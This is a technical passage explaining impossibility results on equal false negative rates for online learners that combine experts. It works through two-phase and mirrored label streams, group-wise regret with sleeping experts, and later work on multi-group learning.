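| $\varepsilon$ | Smallest gap, published constants (points) | Smallest gap, without the rounding (points) |
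|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| 0.0001 | 3.5 | 36.2 |
| 0.001 | no bound | 33.2 |
| 0.01 | no bound | 23.2 |
| 0.05 | no bound | 0.2 |

For small $\varepsilon$, the improved bound is roughly $3/8-1.34\sqrt\varepsilon$. The bound stays positive until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.05, roughly 400 times the published limit.

The same calculation with ordinary regret instead of approximate regret gives a range for the gap. For $\beta=0.3$, if the learner's average regret goes to zero whichever way the second half goes, then $U/T$ goes to zero and $N$ can't stay above $T/18$, so in a long run the gap must lie between 31.1 and 35 points. The gap for multiplicative weights settles at about 31 points on this stream, which is the bottom of the range, so no other group-unaware learner with vanishing regret can have a smaller gap there.

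The guarantee is much weaker on a short run. With 16,000 applicants and two experts, the general regret bound allows about 211 extra errors. If using $h_u$ adds an average of 0.05 errors per round, the learner could use it for about 4,200 of the 8,000 first-half rounds and stay within the bound. The same bound limits the learner to using $h_u$ in 1% of first-half rounds only when the run reaches about 44 million applicants. Algorithms can settle on $h_n$ far sooner than their guarantees require, but how soon depends on the learning rate.

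### Which assumptions matter?

The theorem fails in the easy case of one fixed distribution, so the labels have to change over time, but a single change is enough.

The learner also has to be ignorant of the group of the person it is deciding about. The proof uses this when it splits the learner's reliance on each expert evenly between A and B. Telling the learner the groups of earlier applicants would make no difference, because the next applicant's group is a fresh coin toss. If the learner knew the current applicant's group, it could follow $h_u$ for A and $h_n$ for B at the same time, and the even split would no longer hold. (Blum and colleagues have a second theorem for learners of that kind, with a different stream.)

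The regret guarantee covers every sequence, but the argument needs it only for the two-phase stream and the version with an all-negative second half. A firm with good reason to rule out the all-negative version could follow $h_u$ throughout and have no gap. If the firm were wrong, its regret would be at least $T/8$.

On any one stream, the firm could avoid the gap by accepting a small regret that never vanishes. With $\beta=0.26$, a learner that follows $h_u$ throughout the first half and only then adapts has a regret of about five errors per thousand applicants in the worse case, and both groups have an FNR of 26%. But the adversary can make $h_u$ worse. At $\beta=0.3$, a group-unaware learner whose average regret is at most five per thousand, whichever way the second half goes, still has a gap of at least 24 points in a long run. This follows from the calculation above, with 0.005 as the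 allowance. To be safe on every such stream, the firm would have to tolerate much more regret.

The gap arises without unequal groups, biased experts or an adversary that reacts to the learner. Both experts treat the groups alike in every round, which is more than fairness in isolation requires, and the labels don't depend on what the learner does.

This last point answers part of an objection from an anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Blum and colleagues' paper. The reviewer wanted more justification for letting the adversary choose labels adaptively, and suggested a weaker adversary whose labels come from a distribution. The first theorem already needs only something close to that, with one distribution for each half. The reviewer also considered the assumption that every expert is non-discriminatory a strong one, but accepted it for the impossibility results.

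### Later work

*Constrained Gradient Equilibrium* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses two runs with the same first half, but for a different problem. A forecaster announces the probability of some event in each round and wants the average forecast to match the event's frequency, but no forecast may exceed 1/2. With equal probability, the event either never happens or happens in every round of the second half and in none of the first. A constant forecast of 0 would match the frequency in the first case, and a constant forecast of 1/2 would match it in the second. Yet the forecaster must miss by some fixed amount on average.

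We can derive a lower limit for that amount. Let $a$ be the sum of the first-half forecasts divided by $T$. If the event never happens, the average forecast is too high by at least $a$. If it happens throughout the second half, its frequency is 1/2, but the later forecasts add at most 1/4 to the average forecast, so the average is too low by at least $1/4-a$. The mean of the two errors is therefore at least 1/8, whatever $a$ is.

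Zhang and colleagues also show that the forecaster's task becomes possible again if the event's frequency stays at or below 1/2 in every stretch of some fixed length, not only over the whole run. By analogy, one could require that the same share of each group's qualified people apply in every short stretch. A learner that changes its probabilities slowly would then have nearly equal FNRs. This condition is much stronger than the overall balance in the 2018 theorem.

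In *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021) take a more general approach, treating regret and fairness as running averages that the learner tries to steer into a target set. If that set is closed and convex, the learner can succeed exactly when, for every fixed way of generating the labels, some fixed way of deciding would bring the averages into the set. In their main setting, the learner decides without seeing the group and learns it afterwards.

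The two-phase stream fits this setting, and for any fixed way of generating the labels, following the best expert gives no regret and equal FNRs. The test of Chzhen and colleagues still doesn't imply that a learner can always have both, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. This is because the outcomes with equal FNRs don't form a convex set. An average of two such outcomes can have unequal FNRs, as in the hiring example, where each week was evenhanded but the two weeks combined were very uneven. This can happen because the denominator of the FNR is the number of qualified people, which depends on the labels. Chzhen and colleagues work with measures that divide by the size of the group, which the adversary can't influence. They recover counterparts of the 2018 results on equal average losses, but not the one on FNRs.

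Convexity also helps to explain why a different measure of fairness can be satisfied even on adversarial data. Statistical parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups, whether or not the people are qualified. *Fairness with Exponential Weights* (Pasteris, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives an algorithm that satisfies it exactly in every round, with no assumptions about the losses, provided the learner knows the make-up of the population. Parity doesn't depend on the labels and is a linear condition on the decision rule, so a mixture of rules that have parity also has parity. The learner in that paper also sees each person's group, and its regret is measured only against rules that have parity, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem.

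Another way to avoid the gap is to drop the assumption of an adversary. *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online* (Sun, Ramírez Díaz and colleagues, 2021) also combines a finite set of classifiers and aims for approximate equalized odds, but in a stochastic setting. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) presents impossibility results for a learner that receives a sample from a single distribution and then outputs one rule. The order in which people arrive plays no role there, so those limits have a different cause. None of these works improves the constants in the 2018 theorem or extends it to milder changes in the labels.

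Error rates also create a difficulty that has nothing to do with time. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) replaces the demand for equal treatment with a requirement that each group do about as well as it would under the predictor that suits it best. If performance is measured by the plain average of a group's FPR and FNR, and groups overlap, sometimes no single rule can meet this requirement for both groups, even with all the data available from the start. How much a mistake counts under this measure depends on how many qualified and unqualified people the group has, so the same mistake about a person who belongs to two groups can count much more for one than for the other. If every mistake counts equally, the conflict disappears, and the paper shows that a learner can then do nearly as well for each group as that group's best predictor.

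## Does the gap close if every group has its own guarantee?

At the end of the two-phase stream the firm's learner has zero regret overall, but the people in A would have been better off under $h_u$ alone. For the idealized learner, with 16,000 applicants and $\beta=1/4$, the errors divide like this:

| | Learner | $h_u$ alone | $h_n$ alone | Regret against $h_u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
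| Group B | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | −1,000 |
| Everyone | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

In a run of $T$ applicants, A's regret is $T/16$ and B's is $-T/16$, so they cancel. Multiplicative weights behaves similarly on the earlier trace with $\beta=0.3$ and $\eta=0.05$. Its overall regret is only about 14 because it makes roughly 860 more errors than $h_u$ in A and roughly 850 fewer in B.

An obvious remedy is to count regret separately for each group, as Blum and Lykouris proposed. Group-wise regret covers only the rounds in which members of group $g$ arrive, and compares the learner with the best expert for those rounds:

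$$\mathrm{Reg}(g)=\sum_{t:\,g(t)=g}\sum_f p_f^t\,\ell_f^t-\min_f\sum_{t:\,g(t)=g}\ell_f^t .$$

A learner has a group-wise guarantee if, on every sequence and for every group, this quantity becomes negligible relative to the group's size.

Such a guarantee would end A's disadvantage on the two-phase stream. In both halves of the run, $h_n$ is wrong on half of A's applicants and $h_u$ on only a quarter. The learner would therefore have to follow $h_u$ for nearly all of A's applicants, and A's FNR would be about 25%.

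B's FNR can be anything from 25% to 50%. In the first half, the learner has to follow $h_n$ for nearly everyone from B, because B's applicants might stay unqualified to the end. By the halfway point it has therefore made 1,000 fewer errors on B than $h_u$ would have. In the second half, following $h_n$ adds on average 3/4 of an error more per applicant from B than following $h_u$ would, so the learner can follow $h_n$ for 1,333 of the 4,000 before B's regret rises above zero. B's FNR is 50% if it does so, and 25% if it switches to $h_u$ at once. The gap may disappear, or it may reverse and leave B up to 25 points worse off.

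### The same number of errors, but of different kinds

Regret limits a group's total number of errors, and that total mixes false negatives with false positives. If $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$ that is qualified, then

$$\text{error rate}(g)=\pi_g\,\mathrm{FNR}(g)+(1-\pi_g)\,\mathrm{FPR}(g).$$

The guarantee limits the left-hand side. It puts no separate limit on either term on the right.

A group-wise guarantee can create a gap where there was none. Suppose 60% of A and 40% of B are qualified, people apply in random order, and the experts are $h_p$, which accepts everyone, and $h_n$, which rejects everyone. In A, $h_p$ is wrong 40% of the time and $h_n$ is wrong 60% of the time, and in B these rates are swapped. A learner with vanishing regret on both groups must therefore accept almost everyone from A and reject almost everyone from B, so its FNR approaches 0% in A and 100% in B. This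 happens even in the easy case of one fixed distribution, where a group-unaware learner has equal expected FNRs. But the group-wise guarantee also lowers the error rate to 40% in both groups, whereas a learner that treats the groups alike averages 50% across the two.

The groups in that example differ in how many of their members are qualified. But the gap can also arise between groups that are alike in this respect. Keep the experts $h_n$ and $h_p$, and let a group-unaware learner use multiplicative weights with $\eta=0.05$. First 8,000 people from A apply, then 8,000 from B, with B's labels in the mirrored order:

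| Applicants | Labels | Expert the learner follows |
|---|---|---|
| A, first 200 | All unqualified | Moves from an even split to $h_n$ |
| A, next 7,600 | Alternating | $h_n$ |
| A, last 200 | All qualified | $h_n$, then back to an even split |
| B, first 200 | All qualified | Moves from an even split to $h_p$ |
| B, next 7,600 | Alternating | $h_p$ |
| B, last 200 | All unqualified | $h_p$, then back to an even split |

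After the first 200 applicants, $h_n$ has made 200 fewer errors than $h_p$, so the learner follows $h_p$ with a probability of only about one in 28,500. During the long alternating stretch, each expert is wrong every other time, so the lead hardly changes and the learner keeps rejecting almost everyone. The last 200 people from A are all qualified, which erases the lead. The experts are therefore level when B's applicants start to arrive, and the same thing happens in the opposite direction.

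Half of each group is qualified, and both experts are wrong on exactly half of each group. The learner makes about 4,000.5 errors in each group, so both groups have an error rate of 50% and a regret of about half an error. Yet it turns down about 3,987 of the 4,000 qualified people in A and only 14 of the 4,000 in B, giving FNRs of about 99.7% and 0.3%. A lower learning rate narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At the textbook rate for this run, about 0.0066, the gap is still more than 56 percentage points.

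Running a separate multiplicative-weights learner for each group guarantees low regret within each group on every sequence, not just this one. Here the separate learners would make exactly the same decisions as the single learner, because the experts are tied when B's members start to arrive. With separate learners, the result would hold even if the members of A and B arrived interleaved. So a group-wise guarantee is compatible with almost the largest possible FNR gap.

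It does limit the gap when the experts are good. False positives can't be negative, so the identity above gives

$$\mathrm{FNR}(g)\le\frac{\text{error rate}(g)}{\pi_g}.$$

In the mirrored example, the right-hand side is 100%, so it sets no limit. If instead half of each group were qualified and each group had an expert that erred on 5% of the group's members, the guarantee would keep both FNRs at or below about 10%, and the gap could not be much more than 10 percentage points.

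A gap of that size can still occur. Suppose that, in both groups, one expert misses 10% of qualified people and the other accepts 10% of unqualified people, and neither makes any other errors. Each expert is fair in isolation. With ten times as many applicants in every block of the mirrored example, the learner's false negative rate is about 10% for group A and nearly zero for group B.

### Sleeping experts

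When groups don't overlap, running one learner per group is enough to guarantee low regret in each group. When one applicant can belong to several groups, say by sex, age and region, the separate learners may make different predictions for that applicant. Blum and Lykouris handle overlapping groups with sleeping experts, which may abstain in some rounds and are called awake in the others. The learner can follow only experts that are awake, and its regret against an expert counts only the rounds in which that expert was awake.

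For each expert, the reduction makes one copy that is awake in every round and one copy per group, which sleeps unless a member of that group arrives. With $h_n$, $h_u$ and the groups A and B, there are six copies. The copy of $h_u$ reserved for A is evaluated only on A's applicants, so its good record there isn't affected by the first half of the run, when $h_n$ is never wrong about B. The regret against this copy is by definition A's regret against $h_u$, so any bound on the first also applies to the second.

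For the learner itself, Blum and Lykouris use AdaNormalHedge, an algorithm of Luo and Schapire. For every copy it keeps two numbers. The first, $R$, is how many more errors the learner has made than the copy while the copy was awake. The second, $C$, adds up the same differences round by round without their signs. The copy's weight is

$$w(R,C)=\tfrac12\bigl[\Phi(R+1,C+1)-\Phi(R-1,C+1)\bigr],\qquad \Phi(R,C)=\exp\!\left(\frac{\max(0,R)^2}{3C}\right).$$

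A copy that would have done much better than the learner gets a large weight, and one that would have done worse by at least one full error gets no weight.

If $T(g)$ is the size of group $g$ and $N$ is the number of copies, the group's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T(g)\log N}$, and the overall regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$. With six copies and a group of 8,000 people, the first expression is about 120. For a group of 80, it is about 12, or 15% of the group, so the guarantee is weak for very small groups. The number of copies matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm.

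One cannot control the FNR by treating the qualified members of A as a group of their own, for two reasons. First, the reduction needs to know which copies are awake before the learner decides, but whether an applicant is qualified appears only afterwards. Second, $h_p$ is never wrong on qualified people and $h_n$ is never wrong on unqualified people, so if both are among the experts, a learner with vanishing regret on both subgroups would have to make almost no errors of any kind.

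### Predicted well or predicted equally?

Blum and Lykouris argue that in many settings a group wants accurate predictions for its own members rather than equal accuracy across groups. A student benefits from an honours class only if they can keep up, and a small loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it. A drug helps only the patients for whom it works. They add that demands for balance can backfire in medicine. If a clinic has too little data to predict well for a minority, it could meet the demand by deliberately treating the majority worse, which helps nobody.

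They compare their standard, under which each group should do about as well as it would under its best available rule, to the game-theory condition that no participant should gain by leaving. On the two-phase stream, A would gain by leaving, because an agency that served only A and used $h_u$ would make 1,000 fewer errors. In the mirrored example neither group would gain, because each of the two experts misjudges half of A and half of B. The mirrored outcome is therefore fair by this standard, even though a qualified person is almost certain to be rejected in A and almost certain to be accepted in B.

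The argument is strongest where an undeserved acceptance harms a person about as much as an undeserved rejection would, as may be true of the honours class. This often isn't true of a job, and then A's members lose from their false negatives while B's members gain from their false positives. Blum and Lykouris accept that balance is a useful measure where the decision-maker and the people being judged want different things, and they give the prediction of reoffending as an example.

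The group-wise guarantee also only caps errors, and how far below the cap a group ends up depends on the algorithm. Blum and Lykouris show this with a case in which a group does better by withholding its own expert. One group is the whole population and the other is half of it. A general expert is always wrong about the smaller group and always right about everybody else, and each group also has its own expert, which errs 20% of the time on that group's members. If the larger group withholds its expert, the learner uses the smaller group's expert for that half and the general expert for the rest, and the overall error rate is 10%. If the larger group contributes its expert, AdaNormalHedge gives the general expert no weight because it does so badly on the smaller group, and the overall error rate is at least 15%. Both outcomes satisfy the guarantee, which caps the larger group's error rate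 at about 20%.

### Groups that overlap

Instead of counting all errors alike, a guarantee could cover the plain average of a group's FPR and FNR. For a single group this is possible, even online, if the learner weights each misclassified person according to how many people share their label. It wouldn't help in the mirrored example, where half of each group is qualified and the average of the two rates therefore equals the error rate.

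Blum and Lykouris use an example to prove that it can be impossible when groups overlap. Groups A and B have 100 members each and share 20 of them. The 80 people who belong only to A are all qualified, and the 80 who belong only to B are all unqualified. Each of the shared 20 has a 50% chance of being qualified, and no feature helps predict who is, so about ten are qualified.

One predictor suits A. It accepts A's 80 and rejects the shared 20, so A's FPR is zero and its FNR is 10 out of 90, for an average of 1/18, or 5.6%. A second predictor, which suits B, rejects B's 80 and accepts the shared 20, so B's average is also 1/18.

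A single rule has to decide what to do with the shared 20. Say it accepts each of them with probability $p$ and gets everyone else right. A has only ten unqualified members, all of them shared, so its FPR is $p$, and its FNR is $(1-p)/9$. For B the FPR is $p/9$ and the FNR is $1-p$. The averages are

$$\text{A: }\frac{1+8p}{18},\qquad \text{B: }\frac{9-8p}{18}.$$

The two groups' averages always add up to 10/18, so at least one group has an average of 5/18 (about 28%) or more. That is five times what its own predictor would achieve.

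The conflict arises because wrongly accepting one of the shared people adds a tenth to A's FPR but only a ninetieth to B's, since A has ten unqualified members and B has ninety. Under the ordinary error rate, each mistake adds one hundredth to either group's rate. Whatever $p$ is, about ten of the shared 20 are misclassified, so both groups have an error rate of 10%, the same rate their own predictors would give.

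Equalized odds also fails in this example, because the two FNRs, $(1-p)/9$ and $1-p$, are equal only if $p=1$, and the two FPRs are equal only if $p=0$.

### When the learner cannot see the groups

All this assumes that the learner knows each applicant's group before it decides. A group-unaware learner generally can't have a group-wise guarantee, and the first half of the two-phase stream shows why. Suppose its conditions hold for all 16,000 applicants, with half of A qualified and nobody from B, and $\beta=1/4$. Then $h_u$ is the better expert for A and $h_n$ is the better expert for B. If the learner follows $h_u$ in a share $q$ of the rounds, its expected regret is $2{,}000(1-q)$ on A and $2{,}000q$ on B. These add up to 2,000, so at least one group has an expected regret of 1,000 or more. The overall regret is zero for every $q$, since each expert is wrong about a quarter of all applicants.

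Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, prove a similar result for recommendation systems. They measure regret against recommendations tailored to each user's attributes. If the best recommendation for the whole population is not the best for some group, the total regret of any policy that ignores the current user's group grows in proportion to the number of users. In their simplest case, two thirds of the users like only one item and the other third like only another. The best group-blind policy shows everyone the first item, so a third of the users get an item they don't like, however long the policy runs. The users arrive independently from a fixed distribution, so the loss is not caused by change over time.

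A real learner usually sees something about the applicant, even if not the group. Chzhen and colleagues, whose learner finds out the group only after deciding, worked out when this is enough. Each person's features and group are an independent draw from one distribution, and an adversary controls the labels. They prove that the learner can secure group-wise regret in two situations:

- The features give the group away, because no combination of features occurs in both groups. The learner doesn't need to know the pattern at the start, provided that it can estimate the distribution, and a very slow rate of learning is enough.
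- The group is irrelevant, because it doesn't affect what a decision is worth and the adversary can't use it when choosing labels.

Outside these situations the guarantee may be impossible, and Chzhen and colleagues give two counterexamples. In the first, the adversary sees the groups and makes everyone in one group unqualified and everyone in the other qualified. When applicants' features occur in both groups, any decision that is right for a member of one group is wrong for a member of the other. Within each group, however, a constant decision would never be wrong, so the learner's regret is large on at least one group. In the second, the labels don't matter, but the same conflict arises because members of one group benefit only from one decision and members of the other only from the opposite decision.

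In the first situation, a learner that isn't given group membership can still protect each group by using the same stand-in features that critics of fairness through unawareness object to. A firm that removes both group membership and every stand-in for it from the data loses the guarantee for each group, unless the groups don't differ in any relevant way.

### Many rules and many groups

The original reduction needs a copy of every expert for every group, so it works only if the list of experts is fairly short, which rules out infinite sets such as all linear models. Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret*, avoid this by giving each group an ordinary no-regret learner and treating those learners as the sleeping experts. When a person arrives, AdaNormalHedge chooses among the learners for that person's groups. A group's regret is then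 at most that of its own learner plus a term of order $\sqrt{T(g)\log k}$, where $k$ is the number of groups. Apart from the time the learners themselves need, the running time grows in proportion to $k$. A separate learner for every combination of groups would need far more computation, since ten yes-or-no attributes already give 1,024 combinations.

In experiments on medical costs and census incomes, Acharya and colleagues found that group-wise regret can also fall below zero with this method. Someone who belongs to several groups may get a prediction from any of several models, and this mixture can beat the best single model for a group. Some groups may benefit more than others, so even the gap between groups in total errors can end up larger than the gap between their best models.

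*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies how much data is needed when everyone comes from one fixed distribution. It allows infinitely many groups and rules, and assumes only a routine that finds the best-fitting pair of a group and a rule. Its method needs a sample of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors and the complexity of the collections of groups and rules, to bring every group's excess error, weighted by the group's share of the population, below $\varepsilon$. Earlier methods that relied on such a routine needed about $1/\varepsilon^3$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sample is a multiple of 10,000 people instead of a multiple of a million.

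The improvement doesn't carry over to sequences like the two-phase stream. Okoroafor cites a 2016 proof by Hazan and Koren that, against an unrestricted adversary, no algorithm that relies on an optimization routine can reach vanishing regret in much less time than the square root of the number of experts. For $2^{100}$ rules, that is $2^{50}$ steps, or about a quadrillion. An efficient group-wise guarantee for very large collections of rules therefore needs some restriction on how the data can change.

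The guarantee can also be tighter. Normally a group's excess error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of its members in the sample. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, show that a version of the sleeping-experts method achieves $1/n$ on groups where the best rule is clearly better than its rivals throughout the group. It keeps the slower rate on the others, and it does this without being told which groups are which. For a group of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the faster rate gives 0.01% and the slower one 1%. The best rule's advantage has to be clear in every part of the group where people have the same combination of memberships, not only on average over the whole group.

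Faster learning of this kind brings a group's errors down to those of its best rule sooner, but it closes the FNR gap only if that rule makes few errors. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, study the case in which every group has a perfect rule, though the rule may differ between groups. They again obtain a rate of about $1/n$, even for some infinite collections of groups. A group's FNR is at most its error rate divided by its share of qualified people, so every group's FNR goes to zero and the gap closes. The direct way to compute a predictor with this guarantee is to search for one rule that matches a perfect rule on each group, but they prove that this search is NP-hard. When there aren't too many groups, they suggest training a rule for each and combining the rules with sleeping experts.

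## Does it help to let the learner see the groups?

The simplest way to use group membership is to run one copy of multiplicative weights for each group. Blum and colleagues do this by giving every expert a separate weight for each group. When someone from A applies, the learner follows the experts in proportion to their weights for A, and it updates only those weights once the label appears.

### One copy per group on the two-phase stream

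In the two-phase stream with 16,000 applicants, $\beta=1/4$ and $\eta=0.05$, $h_u$ is the better expert for A's applicants throughout, and A's copy quickly shifts most of its probability to $h_u$. The probabilities it gives to $h_n$ add up to only about 54 over A's 8,000 rounds, and A's FNR is about 25%.

B's copy does worse. By the halfway point, $h_n$ has made 1,000 fewer errors on B than $h_u$ has, and $h_u$ needs 1,333 of B's 4,000 qualified applicants to make up this difference. B's copy rejects nearly all of those 1,333 and then a quarter of the other 2,667, which gives 2,000 rejections and an FNR of 50%.

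The table sets these results, apart from a few errors in the opening rounds, beside those of the idealized group-unaware learner:

| | Qualified, turned down | Unqualified, let through | FNR | FPR | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one learner for everyone | 2,500 | 500 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| B, one learner for everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| A, own copy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
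| B, own copy | 2,000 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 25% |

The gap has reversed, and B's FNR is now 25 points higher than A's, even though the two groups have the same error rate. Blum and colleagues prove that running one copy of the learner per group equalizes total error if each expert's total error is equal across groups. The gap arises because B's copy makes almost all its errors on qualified people, while A's errors are split evenly between qualified and unqualified people. For any $\beta$ below 1/2, the same calculation gives an FNR of $\beta$ for A and $2\beta$ for B.

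The firm makes 4,000 errors either way. With separate copies it turns down 500 fewer qualified people and lets through 500 more unqualified ones.

A group-wise guarantee allows B's FNR to range from 25% to 50% on this stream, and multiplicative weights ends up at the top of that range. With a constant learning rate its regret is never negative, so B's copy has to lose all of the 1,000-error lead it built over $h_u$ in the first half. B's copy recovers faster if each copy also uses the fixed-share step, redistributing 1/16,000 of its weight after each of its rounds. It then switches after about 150 qualified people, and the FNRs are about 26% for A and 28% for B. So a learner that sees the groups can do well on this stream, even though every group-unaware learner with the guarantee fails on it.

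### A stream for learners that see the groups

Hardt and colleagues showed that when the data come from one fixed distribution, a firm that knows the groups can correct an unfair predictor. Blum and colleagues asked whether a learner could also use group membership to compensate for its past mistakes. Their second theorem shows that it cannot when one group is smaller than the other.

Let A be a minority that makes up a share $b<0.49$ of all applicants, and let the experts be $h_n$ and $h_p$, which reject and accept everyone. For every $\alpha$ with

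$$0<\alpha<\frac{0.49-0.99\,b}{1-b}$$

there is an $\varepsilon_0>0$ such that, for every $\varepsilon$ below $\varepsilon_0$, any learner whose expected $\varepsilon$-approximate regret is $o(T)$ against both experts is $\alpha$-unfair in composition with respect to the FNR. The learner may use group membership in any way it likes. The limit on the right is about 43 percentage points if A makes up 10% of applicants, 28 points at 30%, and only 1 point at 49%.

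The proof uses an adaptive adversary. In each round, the adversary computes the learner's current probabilities from past groups and labels, then uses them to choose the new label. It does not need to know which expert the learner will randomly pick.

Suppose that 1,020,100 people apply and 30% of them are from A. The adversary's strategy has two phases:

1. In the first 10,100 rounds, about 3,030 people from A and 7,070 from B apply. Everyone from B is unqualified. A person from A is qualified if the learner is at least 99% likely to follow $h_n$ for that person, and unqualified otherwise.
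2. In the remaining 1,010,000 rounds, everyone from A is unqualified and everyone from B is qualified.

There is also a threat, as in the first theorem. If the learner's algorithm would lead on average to fewer than 30 qualified people from A in the first phase, everyone in the second phase is unqualified.

### Why low regret forces the learner into this

The learner could try to keep its probability of following $h_n$ just below 99% whenever someone from A applies. Nobody from A would then be qualified, so the learner could not wrongly reject anyone from A. But it would wrongly accept each applicant from A with a probability of more than 1%.

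That small chance of error is enough to break the guarantee. If fewer than 30 of the 3,030 people from A are qualified, at least 3,000 are unqualified, and the learner makes more than 30 errors on them. The adversary then makes everyone else unqualified. Over the whole run, $h_n$ errs only on the qualified people from A, so it makes fewer than 30 errors.

The exact threshold is $(99-2\varepsilon)/100$, slightly below 99%. Staying at or below it would raise the learner's errors to at least $(1+2\varepsilon)\times30$, but the guarantee allows only $(1+\varepsilon)\times30$ plus a negligible amount. In a longer run, both numbers and the gap between them grow in proportion to $T$, and the guarantee rules out a gap that grows this way. The learner must therefore go above the threshold often enough to meet at least 30 qualified people from A, and it rejects each of them with probability about 99%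 or more.

No qualified person from A applies in the second phase, so A's FNR stays at 99% however well the learner performs from then on. The learner can narrow the gap only by turning down qualified people from B.

The guarantee against $h_p$ limits how far the learner can go in that direction. At worst, $h_p$ is wrong about all 10,100 people in the first phase and the 303,000 people from A in the second, or 313,100 in all. The learner can make only slightly more errors than this. So even if all its errors were rejections in B, it could turn down only about 313,100 of B's 707,000 qualified people, or 44%. That leaves a gap of at least 55 points.

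This is nearly twice the published figure of 28 points. Blum and colleagues simplify the last step by replacing A's share with its upper limit of 49%, which allows the learner many more rejections in B than it really has. If the calculation keeps A's actual share, B's FNR is at most $(b+0.01)/(1-b)$ for small $\varepsilon$, and the same stream gives a much better bound for small minorities:

| A's share of applicants | Smallest gap, published bound (points) | Smallest gap, with A's actual share (points) |
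|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 87 |
| 30% | 28 | 55 |
| 49% | 1 | 1 |

Running one copy of multiplicative weights per group does worse than any of these bounds require. With $\eta=0.05$, A's copy puts 99% probability on $h_n$ after 90 unqualified people. The next person from A is qualified, which pushes the probability back below 99%, so the one after that is unqualified, and the labels alternate for the rest of the phase. About 1,470 people from A are qualified, and the copy rejects about 1,456 of them. B's copy enters the second phase with a 7,070-error lead for $h_n$. Reversing that lead takes the same number of qualified people, which is 1% of the qualified people from B who apply. The FNRs are 99% for A and 1% for B, yet the error rates are only about 0.5% and 1%. A single copy for everyone would produce almost the same gap.

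### How far the theorem reaches

The adversary here is much less natural than the one in the first theorem, which only had to change the distribution once, at the halfway point. Labels can depend on earlier decisions, as in lending, but it is hard to see why qualified people from one group would apply only when the firm was almost certain to reject them. In practice, though, the adversary can react very little to the learner. Against the separate copies above, it produces 90 unqualified people followed by plain alternation, a pattern that could arise without anyone watching the learner.

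The groups also differ greatly in the share of members who are qualified. Blum and colleagues guarantee only that a share $c=1/101^2$ of A's members are qualified, or about one in 10,000, while 99% of B's are. If A makes up 10% of a million applicants, its FNR may depend on about ten people. In the two-phase stream, by contrast, half of each group is qualified.

The second theorem is stronger in another respect. For multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.01, the published bound in the first theorem gives no gap, but the second theorem still gives one of about 26 points if A makes up 30% of applicants. However, the argument needs a run of about 236 million applicants, because with so few qualified people from A, the excess errors in the threat case take that long to exceed the algorithm's fixed allowance of about 69 errors.

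### Groups of equal size

The bound shrinks to zero as A approaches half of the applicants. In the second phase, $h_p$ is wrong about everyone from A. A learner that sees the groups can correctly reject those people, and each error it avoids this way offsets one that it makes in B. If A is as large as B, the learner can reject everyone and have no regret. Its FNR would then be 100% in both groups, so there would be no gap between them.

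Blum and colleagues point out that their result can't extend to the fully balanced case, in which the groups are the same size and half of each is qualified. If $h_n$ and $h_p$ are the only experts, each is wrong about exactly half of all applicants, so a learner that tosses a coin for every applicant has zero expected regret and an FNR of 50% in both groups. But this learner has no general regret guarantee. If everyone were unqualified, it would be wrong about half of them, while $h_n$ would be wrong about none. Blum and colleagues left open whether a learner can be fair for some group sizes and shares of qualified people.

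For a learner with a group-wise guarantee, a variation on their strategy answers the question in the balanced case. This argument isn't in the 2018 paper. Let the adversary apply the 99% rule to A for the whole run, so that a person from A is qualified exactly when the learner is at least 99% likely to follow $h_n$. Write $P$ for the number of qualified people in A and $N$ for the number of unqualified ones. The learner's loss on A is then at least

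$$0.99\,P+0.01\,N .$$

On the same people, $h_n$ makes $P$ errors and $h_p$ makes $N$. Vanishing regret against $h_n$ means that $0.99P+0.01N$ can't be much more than $P$, so $N$ can't be much more than $P$. Likewise, vanishing regret against $h_p$ means that $P$ can't be much more than $N$. The two numbers are therefore nearly equal, so about half of A is qualified, although the adversary never aimed for that. By construction, A's FNR is at least 99%.

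For B, the adversary reverses this rule, so a person is unqualified exactly when the learner is at least 99% likely to follow $h_p$. Again, about half the group is qualified. The learner wrongly accepts at least 99% of B's unqualified people. Since its total loss on B can't be much more than the number of those people, it wrongly rejects very few qualified ones, and B's FNR is at most about 1%. The gap between the two groups' FNRs is therefore at least about 98 points, and a threshold closer to 100% makes it larger. The mirrored example, in which A's labels began with 200 unqualified people and B's with 200 qualified ones, is a special case of this construction.

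So in the fully balanced case, low regret within each group rules out equal FNRs. The argument fails for a learner that has only the overall guarantee, because it can offset extra errors in one group with fewer in the other. If the learner tossed a coin for everyone, this adversary would make all of A unqualified and all of B qualified, and the learner would do no worse overall than either expert.

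No later work appears to have settled what a learner with only the overall guarantee can achieve. The framework of Chzhen and colleagues covers a learner that sees the groups, since the group can be one of the applicant's features, but they have no result on false negative rates.

### May a firm use group membership at all?

If a firm runs one copy of the learner per group, it decides differently about people because of their group. Just after the change in the two-phase stream, a qualified person from A has a 25% chance of rejection, while an equally qualified person from B applying on the same day is almost certain to be rejected. A firm can also record group membership and use it to compare the groups' error rates afterwards, which the law treats very differently from using it to make decisions.

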